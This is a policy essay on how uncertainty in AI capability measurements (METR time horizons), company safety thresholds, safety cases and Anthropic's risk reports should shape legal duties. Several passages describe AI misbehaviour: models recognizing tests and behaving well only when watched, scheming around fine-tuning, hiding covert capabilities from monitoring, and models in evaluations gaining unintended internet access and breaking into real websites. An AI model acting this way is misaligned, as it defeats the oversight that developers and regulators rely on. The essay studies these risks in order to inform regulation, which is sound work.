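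The version of the test that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and averages their successful times, or estimates the time if nobody has finished. Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

Here *P*(*t*) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The same curve gives the horizon at other success rates. At 80% it is

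*h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

A model's time horizon can vary greatly with the success rate required. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon a little over one hour. A statute that mentioned "a time horizon of eight hours" without a success rate would leave room for dispute over a roughly tenfold difference. The right rate depends on the danger. For example, someone who can check the result and try again can do a lot of harm with a model that succeeds half the time.

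To get an error bar, METR draws tasks at random from its test suite, with some repeated and others left out, and fits the curve again. It does this many times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of results. The range reflects chance in the attempts and, more importantly, in which tasks ended up in the suite.

### One threshold, three answers

Suppose a law imposes extra duties once a model's 50% horizon reaches eight hours, about one working day. The first two rows below use the intervals in *Time Horizon 1.1*, and the third uses the interval for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

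| Model | Lower end | Estimate | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.5 hours: no duty | 1 hour: no duty | 1.8 hours: no duty |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.8 hours: no duty | 5.3 hours: no duty | 12.2 hours: duty |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.3 hours: no duty | 12 hours: duty | 66 hours: duty |

A rule that specifies only "eight hours" leaves unclear which column to use. The evidence on Opus 4.6 doesn't exclude a horizon of 5.3 hours or one of 66 hours, so the developer could cite the first figure and the official could cite the second.

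Because horizons grow so quickly, the choice of column mostly affects when a rule takes effect. The upper end for Opus 4.5 is 4.3 times the lower end, or about 2.1 doublings. METR put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, so a rule based on the upper end would take effect about nine months earlier than one based on the lower end. With an interval as wide as the one for Opus 4.6, the difference would be about 16 months.

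A rule based on the upper end gives developers a reason to pay for better tests, as with the cautious end of a benchmark dose in chemical regulation. Better tests can bring the upper end closer to the estimate. When METR revised its tests, it increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper end for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

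### Errors outside the interval

The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 could fall above or below the threshold depending on how METR analysed the data. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) works through several alternatives. Where the paper gives a percentage but no new estimate, the last column applies that percentage to the 12 hours.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon | New estimate |
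|---|---|---|
| Leave out tasks whose text and solutions are public | 40% lower | 7.2 hours |
| Fit a different reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower | As low as 7.8 hours |
| Correct for errors in the human times | About 30% lower, but possibly anywhere from 0% to 60% | About 8.4 hours |
| Treat every task under 15 minutes as a success | 25% lower | 9 hours |
| Count no task as longer than eight hours | 10–15% lower | 10.2–10.8 hours |

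The fourth row shows a lower 50% point for a model that never fails an easy task, even though that model would be better than the real one. The real model's occasional failures on very easy tasks force the fitted curve to slope gently, which pushes its 50% point to the right. Removing them makes the curve steeper and moves that point back. An official would find it hard to explain in court why a model with fewer failures falls under a lighter duty.

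METR concludes that reasonable choices generally leave the estimate inside its interval, and that task selection is still the largest source of uncertainty. Both points are fair, but the first holds partly because the interval is wide. The human times are especially rough. By METR's analysis, 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates made without a successful attempt fall within a factor of four. People had been timed on only five of the 31 longest tasks.

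*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through to the final figures. This widened the intervals by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the human attempts that failed raised horizons by 28–47%, so not every correction lowers them. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Researchers therefore know how fast horizons are growing much better than they know any one model's horizon, so a rule that depends on a particular model's horizon has to use the less certain figure.

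Equal increases in task length also don't mean equal increases in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data without METR's assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. In the new fit, difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A threshold at 20 minutes would have given regulators very little warning, because a small improvement could carry a model past it.

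The early estimates also depended on very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take one to two hours, yet its first estimated horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours, which pulled the curve down. The post argues against drawing large conclusions from 14 tasks. If a legal duty had depended on those tasks, a developer could have delayed or avoided it by leaving a few unsolved.

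### Harder to measure

As models improve, they fail fewer of the test tasks, which leaves little data for estimating the top of the curve. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

Harder tasks are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, excluding the cost of designing the tasks.

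METR built new tasks for its November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Some would take people far longer than the earlier tasks, and some are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a story in MIT Technology Review. In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

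These results matter for any rule about AI that automates research, because choosing what to study is more like designing an evaluation than fixing a bug. They are also harder to put in a statute, because a court can check whether a program ran but would have much less evidence for assessing a result described as "useful, in the opinion of METR's staff".

Updating a test can change a model's results even if the model stays the same. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Most of these shifts stayed within the old uncertainty intervals, but drafters should still name the version of the test in the rule. Otherwise, an update by the test's developer could bring a model under a duty or release it from one.

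### Acting without proof

AI companies have faced this problem in their own policies, which set thresholds for dangerous abilities and promise safeguards when a model reaches them. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These aim to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to stop thieves from copying the model.

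Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the stronger ASL-3 safeguards. Its policy required them if a model reached the threshold, or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. Anthropic had concluded that the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, didn't need them. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reported that the company couldn't rule out the danger for Opus 4.

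The decision was easier because the safeguards were reversible and had fairly small drawbacks. Anthropic added classifiers that screen for a narrow class of weapons-related requests. They needed moderate extra computing and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Anthropic also said it might remove or adjust the protections if later tests showed that the model was below the capability threshold. Under the cost-based threshold, *C* was small and *H* very large, so even a low probability of danger was enough to justify the safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives a further reason, which is that the company had begun preparing before it had a model that needed the safeguards, because it thought near-future models increasingly might.

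In the same announcement, Anthropic said it had ruled out that Opus 4 needed the next level, ASL-4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the company promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but its May 2025 policy contained no public definition. A spokesperson replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 version. Even so, without a public definition of ASL-4, outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic has ruled it out.

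Two months after Anthropic's decision, OpenAI made a similar one. Its Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards for models with "High" capability in biology, meaning those that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in July 2025, and the reasoning version of GPT-5 in August, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that either could give such help. Two competitors, under different policies, had thus accepted doubt about safety as sufficient reason to add safeguards.

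### Acting on a forecast

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because of models that didn't exist yet. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the two ways to meet this threshold under the company's current policy, in force since July 2026. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The second applies if Anthropic will "observe or expect" a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have brought at baseline. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

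On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the document accompanying Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The statements are compatible because the first is about one model and the second is about expected progress.

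METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the interval as roughly 1.3 to 3. If the threshold is 2, the estimate matches it, but the interval extends both below and well above it. This comparison is approximate because METR's baseline differs slightly from the one in Anthropic's policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from the same evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

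Under Anthropic's policy the disagreement hardly matters, because observing and expecting have the same effect. The company gave a good reason for including expectations. Much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators", such as benchmark trends, which show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic also admitted in a filing that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

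However, outsiders can't check the forecast. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models, to keep confidential information from other developers. In the filing, Anthropic doesn't say which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. It is also vague about what it will do next, saying that it is still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. Its policy lists plans for this stage, such as recording critical development work and using AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by staff and by AI systems. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to alone.

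### Three triggers a law could use

A legislature could copy any of these approaches. Let *T* be the level of ability at which the danger begins, and *L* and *U* the lower and upper ends of the interval around a model's measured ability. A model is shown to be dangerous if *L* ≥ *T*, and it is not shown to be safe if *U* ≥ *T*. It is expected to become dangerous if a forecast for it or its successor reaches *T* by some date.

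A trigger that requires a model to be **shown to be dangerous** places the fewest burdens on harmless models, and a developer can challenge the evidence in court. It suits duties that do a lot of damage if they turn out to be unnecessary, such as withdrawing a model that hospitals use. But it misses many dangerous models. If errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale and intervals are as wide as the one for Opus 4.5, a model with a true horizon of 16 hours would escape a duty with an eight-hour threshold slightly more than half the time. The developer also runs many of the tests and has no reason to look hard for proof that would restrict its own product.

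If the duty applies whenever a model is **not shown to be safe**, the mistakes are reversed. Under the same assumptions, a model whose true horizon was only four hours would have a slightly better than even chance of coming under the duty. But this trigger gives developers a reason to test well. It makes most sense when the duty is light and easy to lift, as ASL-3 mostly was.

A trigger based on the upper end of the interval works badly when nobody has a test hard enough to show that a model is safe. As models master the available tasks, the upper end rises towards infinity, and the trigger applies to every leading model, however dangerous it is. A large company can pay a million dollars for new tasks, but a small one may have to accept the restriction. Drafters can reduce these problems by exempting models that are clearly weak, with a number to define phrases such as "sufficiently far below",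 and by stating what evidence is enough to lift the duty. They should also require an independent check on elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full abilities, because otherwise the easiest way to pass is to test the model badly.

A rule can impose duties when a developer expects its model to become dangerous. This gives the developer time to build good security, which takes months and will come too late if work starts only once the model crosses the threshold. But a forecast can't be proven wrong until its date arrives, and a developer that takes on duties by making an alarming forecast will learn to make less alarming ones or stop forecasting.

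A statute could specify the calculation instead of relying on the developer's opinion, for example by extending the current horizon at a fixed doubling time. Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 5.3 hours. With a doubling time of 131 days, the projection for three months later is 8.6 hours, so the eight-hour duty to prepare would begin at once. With METR's longer-run figure of about 196 days, the projection is 7.4 hours and the duty would not begin. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, which is above both projections, although its interval includes both.

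Past data can't settle which formula to use. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable models to METR's results and finds that they match past data about equally well but give very different forecasts. These differences matter less over three months than over three years, so a forecast trigger is easier to defend with a short horizon. It is also easier to defend for duties that are useful even if the forecast is wrong, such as improving security or giving a regulator notice. Banning the release of today's model because of what its successor might do would require much better forecasts than anyone has.

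## Safety cases and risk reports: how much confidence an argument earns

A developer can't decide from test results alone whether to release a model. Someone has to argue from "the model failed these hacking tasks" to "releasing it is acceptably safe", and that argument can be wrong even if the testing was perfect. Engineers write such reasoning down in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The UK formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers are supposed to maintain them from the start of a system's development until its decommissioning.

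### How a safety case is built

The simplest safety case for an AI model is that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. This is called an inability argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one that lists several dangerous capabilities and gives evidence that the model lacks each. Goemans and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out a fuller version for hacking. Their top claim is that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". It rests on the narrower claims that the model would not help attackers with conventional attacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

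To support the claim about conventional attacks, a developer describes how an attack might happen, chooses tasks that stand in for the dangerous work, and tests the model on them. The argument rests on a claim about the results, such as "the model scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice on these tasks". Anyone who checks the results can be almost certain of that claim. The claim about attacks is less certain, because the developer has to generalize from these tasks to real attacks, and from the testers' setup to any realistic setting.

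Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, expanded the claim about new kinds of attack, using invented details. Part of their example looks like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| **Claim** | The developer would detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days |
| **Argument** | Monitoring detects the attack within a day, the developer revises its safety case, and it shuts the model down within another day, with no delay between the steps |
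| **Evidence** | The emergency shutdown worked in a test |
| **Defeater** | Staff may not follow the shutdown plan under pressure |

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a step in the argument. It can be evidence that a claim is false, such as past attacks that went undetected for months. It can also be a flaw in the evidence, or a reason why sound evidence doesn't support the claim. For example, a successful drill is weak evidence of what executives will do when a shutdown would cost them a lot of money.

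In another step of the example, the developer argues that because no new kind of attack has ever caused more than $1 billion of damage in the week after its detection, an attack using AI won't either. The developer has to write down why the past is a good guide here, which shows reviewers what to challenge. Barrett and colleagues point out that the step also counts only money, so it would miss deaths in a hospital whose computers had failed.

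Leading developers would now struggle to make an inability argument about hacking. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. A developer in that position can argue that its safeguards would stop the model from doing harm, or that the model can be trusted not to try. Both claims are harder to test than whether the model can solve a task.

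### Earned and assumed confidence

The top claim of a safety case is usually a yes or no, but the person approving the release will want to know how sure the developer is. Barrett and colleagues looked for an answer in Assurance 2.0, a method by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Developers first build a logically sound argument for the claim, then search for defeaters and try to answer them, and finally list any remaining doubts and decide whether they are acceptable.

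In the first stage, developers treat a claim as true once the evidence for it is strong enough, so some doubt is lost within the argument before anyone writes a summary. Bloomfield and Rushby don't specify how strong the evidence must be, since that depends on the danger.

They do offer ways to measure how much a piece of evidence contributes. If *P*(*C*) is the probability of a claim before seeing the evidence and *P*(*C*|*E*) is the probability afterwards, the simplest measure is

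*P*(*C*|*E*) − *P*(*C*).

Suppose two developers are each 95% sure that their model can't break into a bank. One was 50% sure before testing and the other 94%. The tests added 45 percentage points for the first developer and one point for the second, whose confidence is almost entirely an assumption. A regulator who sees only "95%" can't tell how much of each developer's confidence came from testing.

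### A panel of fifty language models

Some probabilities in a safety case are forecasts of what people will do, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable model. Barrett and colleagues tried to make these forecasts reproducible with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see each other's answers and revise their own. They used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the experts and assigned them roles such as economist or policy analyst. The process stopped after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below ten percentage points.

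On 100 forecasting questions whose answers were already known, the panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters on the website Metaculus. The researchers then asked it how likely eight defeaters from the hacking template were to hold:

| Defeater | Panel's estimate |
|---|---|
| Attackers' own data undermine the evaluation | 73% |
| Cyber risks outpace monitoring | 71% |
| Serious attacks stay undisclosed | 69% |
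| Combined scores miss real capabilities | 68% |
| Developers have reasons not to shut a model down | 67% |
| Evaluators under pressure choose biased tasks | 66% |
| The developer can't see how others enhance the model | 62% |
| The model schemes and gets around fine-tuning | 19% |

When the researchers repeated the procedure ten times, the estimates typically varied by four to seven points. This shows that the method is repeatable, but fifty copies of one model can all make the same mistake. The researchers also set how much the copies disagreed by adjusting how random the model's answers were. Copies that changed their estimates less between rounds counted for more, but a copy can keep its estimate without good grounds for it. Seven of the eight estimates are so close together that a developer could hardly use them to decide which problem to fix first.

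The estimates describe an unfinished template, and Barrett and colleagues expect developers to deal with most of these defeaters before relying on the argument.

### Why seven steps need 99.3% each

A safety case often depends on every step of its argument holding. Barrett and colleagues took a fragment with just seven components and used two methods from Assurance 2.0 to work out how sure one would have to be of each component to be 95% sure of the conclusion.

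The product method assumes that the components are independent. If *c* is the confidence in each, the confidence in the conclusion is *c*^7, so

*c* = 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.9927.

The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubt in each component, 1 − *c*, and assumes the worst case, in which no two doubts overlap. The total doubt may not exceed 5%, so

7(1 − *c*) = 0.05, which gives *c* ≈ 0.9929.

Both methods give 99.3% after rounding. The second, which adds up the doubts, doesn't assume that the components are independent. Neither does EFSA's rule for adding up the chances that a food limit is exceeded. With a more attainable 95% confidence in each component, confidence in the conclusion falls to 70% by the product method and 65% by the sum of doubts.

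Real safety cases are much longer. With 70 components at 99.3% confidence each, multiplying the confidences gives 61% for the whole case, and subtracting the summed doubts from 100% gives 51%. Barrett and colleagues think it would be very hard to reach 99.3% for even one component that involves a forecast. They leave open whether any practical method could reach the confidence required when the potential harms are catastrophic.

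Demanding a high overall confidence number would also reward developers for breaking their claims into fewer parts. A developer that writes "our monitoring works" as one claim and gives it 95% gets a higher total than one that divides the same claim into seven parts and gives each 95%. Yet the second safety case is more useful, since a reviewer can see what the monitoring depends on.

### Shared errors and second arguments

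The answer changes when the components can fail for the same reason. Suppose all seven depend on the model not recognizing tests, and there is a 5% chance that it recognizes them. If nothing else can go wrong, the components all fail together or not at all, so confidence is 95% in each one and in the conclusion. In a chain, shared causes of error make the product method underestimate confidence in the conclusion.

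Given the panel's eight estimates, the chance that none of the defeaters holds would be about one in 3,700 if they were independent and 27% if they overlapped as much as possible. The panel didn't estimate the overlap, so its numbers are compatible with any chance from zero to 27%.

A developer can also support one claim with two separate arguments, either of which would be enough. If each has a 10% chance of failing and they are independent, the chance that both fail is 1%, so confidence in the claim rises from 90% to 99%. To reach 95% confidence with two independent seven-step arguments, a developer needs 96.4% confidence in each step, compared with 99.3% for a single seven-step argument.

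Here, shared causes of error do harm. Suppose half of each argument's 10% comes from the possibility that the model behaves well only when it detects a test. The chance that both arguments fail is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526² ≈ 5.3%,

and confidence falls from 99% to 94.7%. The developer could perfect everything else in both arguments and still not get above 95%.

A second test therefore helps most when it could have gone wrong in a different way from the first. Assurance 2.0 expresses this as

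*P*(*C*|*E*₁ and *E*₂) / *P*(*C*|*E*₁) = *P*(*E*₂|*C* and *E*₁) / *P*(*E*₂|*E*₁).

A second result raises confidence a lot when it would be expected if the claim were true but would otherwise be surprising, even after the first result. Suppose a first test has made someone 80% sure of a claim. If the model then passes a near copy of that test, which it had a 98% chance of passing overall and a 99% chance if the claim is true, their confidence rises to 81%. If it instead passes a very different test, which it had an 80% chance of passing overall and a 95% chance if the claim is true, their confidence rises to 95%.

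### Two places to put a probability

The claim in a safety case can include a probability, as in "the chance that this model contributes to a cyberattack costing over $1 billion this year is at most 1%". The safety case can also come with a level of confidence in the argument for that claim. Barrett and colleagues compare this confidence to the reliability of a weather forecaster who is right 19 times in 20, which is 95% whatever the forecast for tomorrow is.

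A regulator should ask developers to state the probability of harm in the claim itself. The cost-based threshold requires this probability, and "we are 95% confident that the risk is acceptable" doesn't provide it. That wording also lets the developer decide what "acceptable" means. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise advise anyone who wants to establish a probability to put it in the claim and argue for it directly.

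Doubt about the argument still matters. Let *z* be the probability of harm given in the claim, *c* the confidence in the argument, and *b* the probability of harm if the argument is wrong. The overall probability is then

*cz* + (1 − *c*)*b*.

With *z* at 1%, *c* at 90% and *b* at 20%, the overall probability is 2.9%, of which two percentage points come from the possibility that the argument is wrong. A claim of zero risk, with 80% confidence, would give an overall probability of 4%. The more modest claim is safer to rely on because the argument for it is stronger.

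Nobody can estimate *b* well, because it depends on what the developer has overlooked. If *b* were 50%, the overall probability in the first example would be 5.9%, and a regulator with a 5% threshold would decide the other way. The regulator should therefore ask for the main defeaters and what would happen if each held, instead of a second percentage.

Carmakers and aircraft software engineers often avoid the question by following a standard that specifies how much safety work each level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues found no such standard for frontier AI in early 2025.

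### Critics of the numbers

Safety engineers are mostly sceptical of putting numbers on confidence. In a survey of 19 practitioners that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 viewed such methods negatively and one viewed them positively. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway reviewed the methods and found that some gave implausible results, and that their inventors usually illustrated them with examples instead of testing them against experiments or past failures. They wanted more validation before anyone used the methods to approve a critical system.

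Bloomfield and Rushby expect Assurance 2.0 to escape this criticism because engineers calculate probabilities only for arguments they have already judged sound, and the calculations are conservative. But they also say that the absolute values mean little and that the probabilities are useful mainly for comparing versions of an argument. Their view implies that a law shouldn't require "95% confidence in the safety case".

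The comparisons can still be useful, because a developer that has to estimate its doubt about each step will find the weakest ones. Barrett and colleagues report that producing the numbers can improve the safety case even when the total isn't credible. They also want people outside the company to search for defeaters, since developers usually want their own argument to succeed.

### Anthropic's risk report

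Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is a 186-page argument of this kind, covering the company's models as of 15 July. One of them, "Model 2", was more capable than anything Anthropic had released, and the company planned to use it only internally. The report's longest argument concerns misalignment, meaning model reasoning that a fully informed, reasonable person would consider unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable.

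Anthropic divides the risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that is pervasive, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. For each, the expected harm that remains is

probability × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent.

The company fills in the formula with words instead of numbers. For example, it judges unknown severe, pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", and says catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

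It supports "very unlikely" with four weaker findings. Tests of these models' behaviour and experience with earlier models each suggest that this misalignment is "unlikely". Experiments designed to produce misaligned models suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely", as does a review of how the company trained these models.

Several weak pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose each of the four findings, taken alone, would lower a neutral reader's estimate from 50% to 30%. If all four were independent, together they would lower it to about 3%. Two independent findings would lower it to 16%, and four that all reflected the same underlying evidence would leave it at 30%. The conclusion depends heavily on how much the findings overlap. They probably overlap somewhat, because a model that could hide its intentions from this year's tests might have had predecessors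 that did the same.

Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company admits many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. He also doubts that safeguards would be somewhat likely to work against pervasive misalignment, since in that scenario the misalignment has already escaped detection. Suppose there is a 5% chance that such misalignment exists, and safeguards normally fail 40% of the time. Multiplying the two gives a 2% chance that the misalignment exists and the safeguards fail, but if whatever hid the misalignment would also defeat the safeguards, the chance is close to 5%.

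Mowshowitz's best evidence against the claim that Anthropic would notice serious trouble comes from the company's own tests. Models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in an evaluation and broke into real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

According to the passage Mowshowitz quotes, the claims support a rating of "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because of increased uncertainty. Mowshowitz points out that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is rated "low" on its own in another claim, so the total could hardly have been "very low" even without the added uncertainty.

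### What METR agreed with

METR's staff reviewed this argument in October, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and much less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

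METR had already agreed, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, partly because the models' capabilities were limited. Anthropic's models improved greatly over the next year. In a spring 2026 update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and said that the errors it had found reflected a standard of rigour that would be insufficient for more capable models. In August, Axios quoted Anthropic as saying it was less confident about Model 2 than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

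Safety arguments that did not rely on limited capabilities also had problems. METR (2026) warned in March that models' awareness of being tested might weaken Anthropic's evidence that they were aligned. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* addressed a different danger, AI that automates research. It found that the February edition of the risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. That conclusion had rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

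### Low risk for different reasons

Two developers can face the same risk today but very different risks next year. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is misaligned, capable enough to cause it, and able to get past the safeguards.

| | Misaligned | Capable enough | Safeguards fail | Risk now | Risk once a model is certainly capable enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 50% | 2% | 50% | 0.5% | 25% |
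| Developer B | 2% | 50% | 50% | 0.5% | 1% |

A regulator who reads "0.5%" or "low" in both safety cases would treat A and B alike. But A is safe only because its models are weak, and it is probably trying hard to make them stronger. The table makes A look better than it should, because a more capable model would probably also be better at getting past safeguards.

The duty should therefore depend on what keeps the risk low:

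| Why the risk is low | What could change that | Suitable duty |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't cause the harm | A more capable model | Reassess before using each more capable model |
| Safeguards would stop it | A failure of monitoring or security | Test the safeguards regularly and report failures |
| The model wouldn't try | Signs that it behaves differently when unobserved | Let outsiders test it, and repeat the tests after further training |
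| Nobody has found a danger | Better tests | Run those tests by a fixed date |

In METR's view, Anthropic belonged mostly in the first row in August. A duty that began only at public release would not have covered Model 2, which Anthropic kept for its own use, so the reassessment has to come before internal use as well.

A risk rating also can't replace an early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A law that used this threshold might have required the company to start preparing in July, while one that required action only at high risk would not have required anything.

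### What redaction does to an outsider

The public sees less of the argument than the reviewers do. Anthropic said it had removed text from its published 2025 pilot report that might help people misuse its models, or that was commercially sensitive and had too little public benefit to justify publishing. METR saw the removed text and could comment on whether removing it was appropriate.

Both reasons for redaction can be good ones, but readers still have to ask which evidence a company would prefer to remove. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's monitoring is weak. If the company would withhold examples 80% of the time when its monitoring is weak and 40% of the time when it is strong, then seeing that it withheld them should raise the outsider's estimate to

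(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 33%.

If the company would withhold them equally often in both cases, the estimate should stay at 20%. Outsiders rarely know these rates, so they depend on a reviewer who has seen the evidence. METR's review reported that examples missing from the public version made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested, so readers could tell which way to adjust their estimates without seeing the examples.

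The reviewer's freedom to publish matters too. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review, though Jurkovic and colleagues say that it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. If a company can veto reviews, outsiders may see only the favourable ones. Anthropic allowed such a critical review to be published, which is some evidence that it didn't use its veto to hide unfavourable ones, but a regulator would do better to forbid vetoes than to infer how companies use them.

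For its November assessment of research acceleration, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It could share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted, so readers can check more of the reasoning themselves.

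### One page for a decision-maker

A minister or chief executive won't read 186 pages. Barrett and colleagues recommend showing executives confidence in pictures where possible, for example, one could shade the weak steps in a diagram of the argument. A colour needs a published meaning as much as "likely" does, though, and a diagram leaves out things that the decision depends on. A one-page summary of Anthropic's argument about misalignment could keep the following:

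| What to keep | Example |
|---|---|
| Conclusion, scope and date | The risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low on 15 July 2026; honest mistakes by models are not included |
| Probability | The range that "low" stands for, and the size of harm it refers to |
| Main support | Limited capabilities, according to METR |
| Assumption that most of the argument needs | The models have no strong covert capabilities |
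| Strongest reasons for doubt | Models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes; the company overlooked unintended internet access in its own tests |
| Outside opinion | METR's best guess is also "low", but it found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment |
| Withheld evidence | Examples that made monitoring look weaker to METR |
| Expiry | The next clearly more capable model, or any sign of covert capabilities |

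If the page is too long, its writer should shorten the outline of the argument before cutting the expiry condition. A minister can ask why the risk was low, but one who doesn't know the conclusion has expired will keep relying on it.

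## Uncertainty in AI laws, codes and thresholds

A developer can write an honest risk report and still have no duty to act on it, because its duties depend on what a law or code requires for each finding. The European Union has the most detailed rules of this kind, and California and New York have shorter ones. None of them uses a calibrated uncertainty scale like the IPCC's. A duty can still depend on uncertainty without such a scale, so it helps to ask whether the duty in each clause would change if the evidence were stronger or weaker.

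### The EU's training threshold

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", who must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Systemic risk roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. Article 51, which Holistic AI's *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces, presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication).

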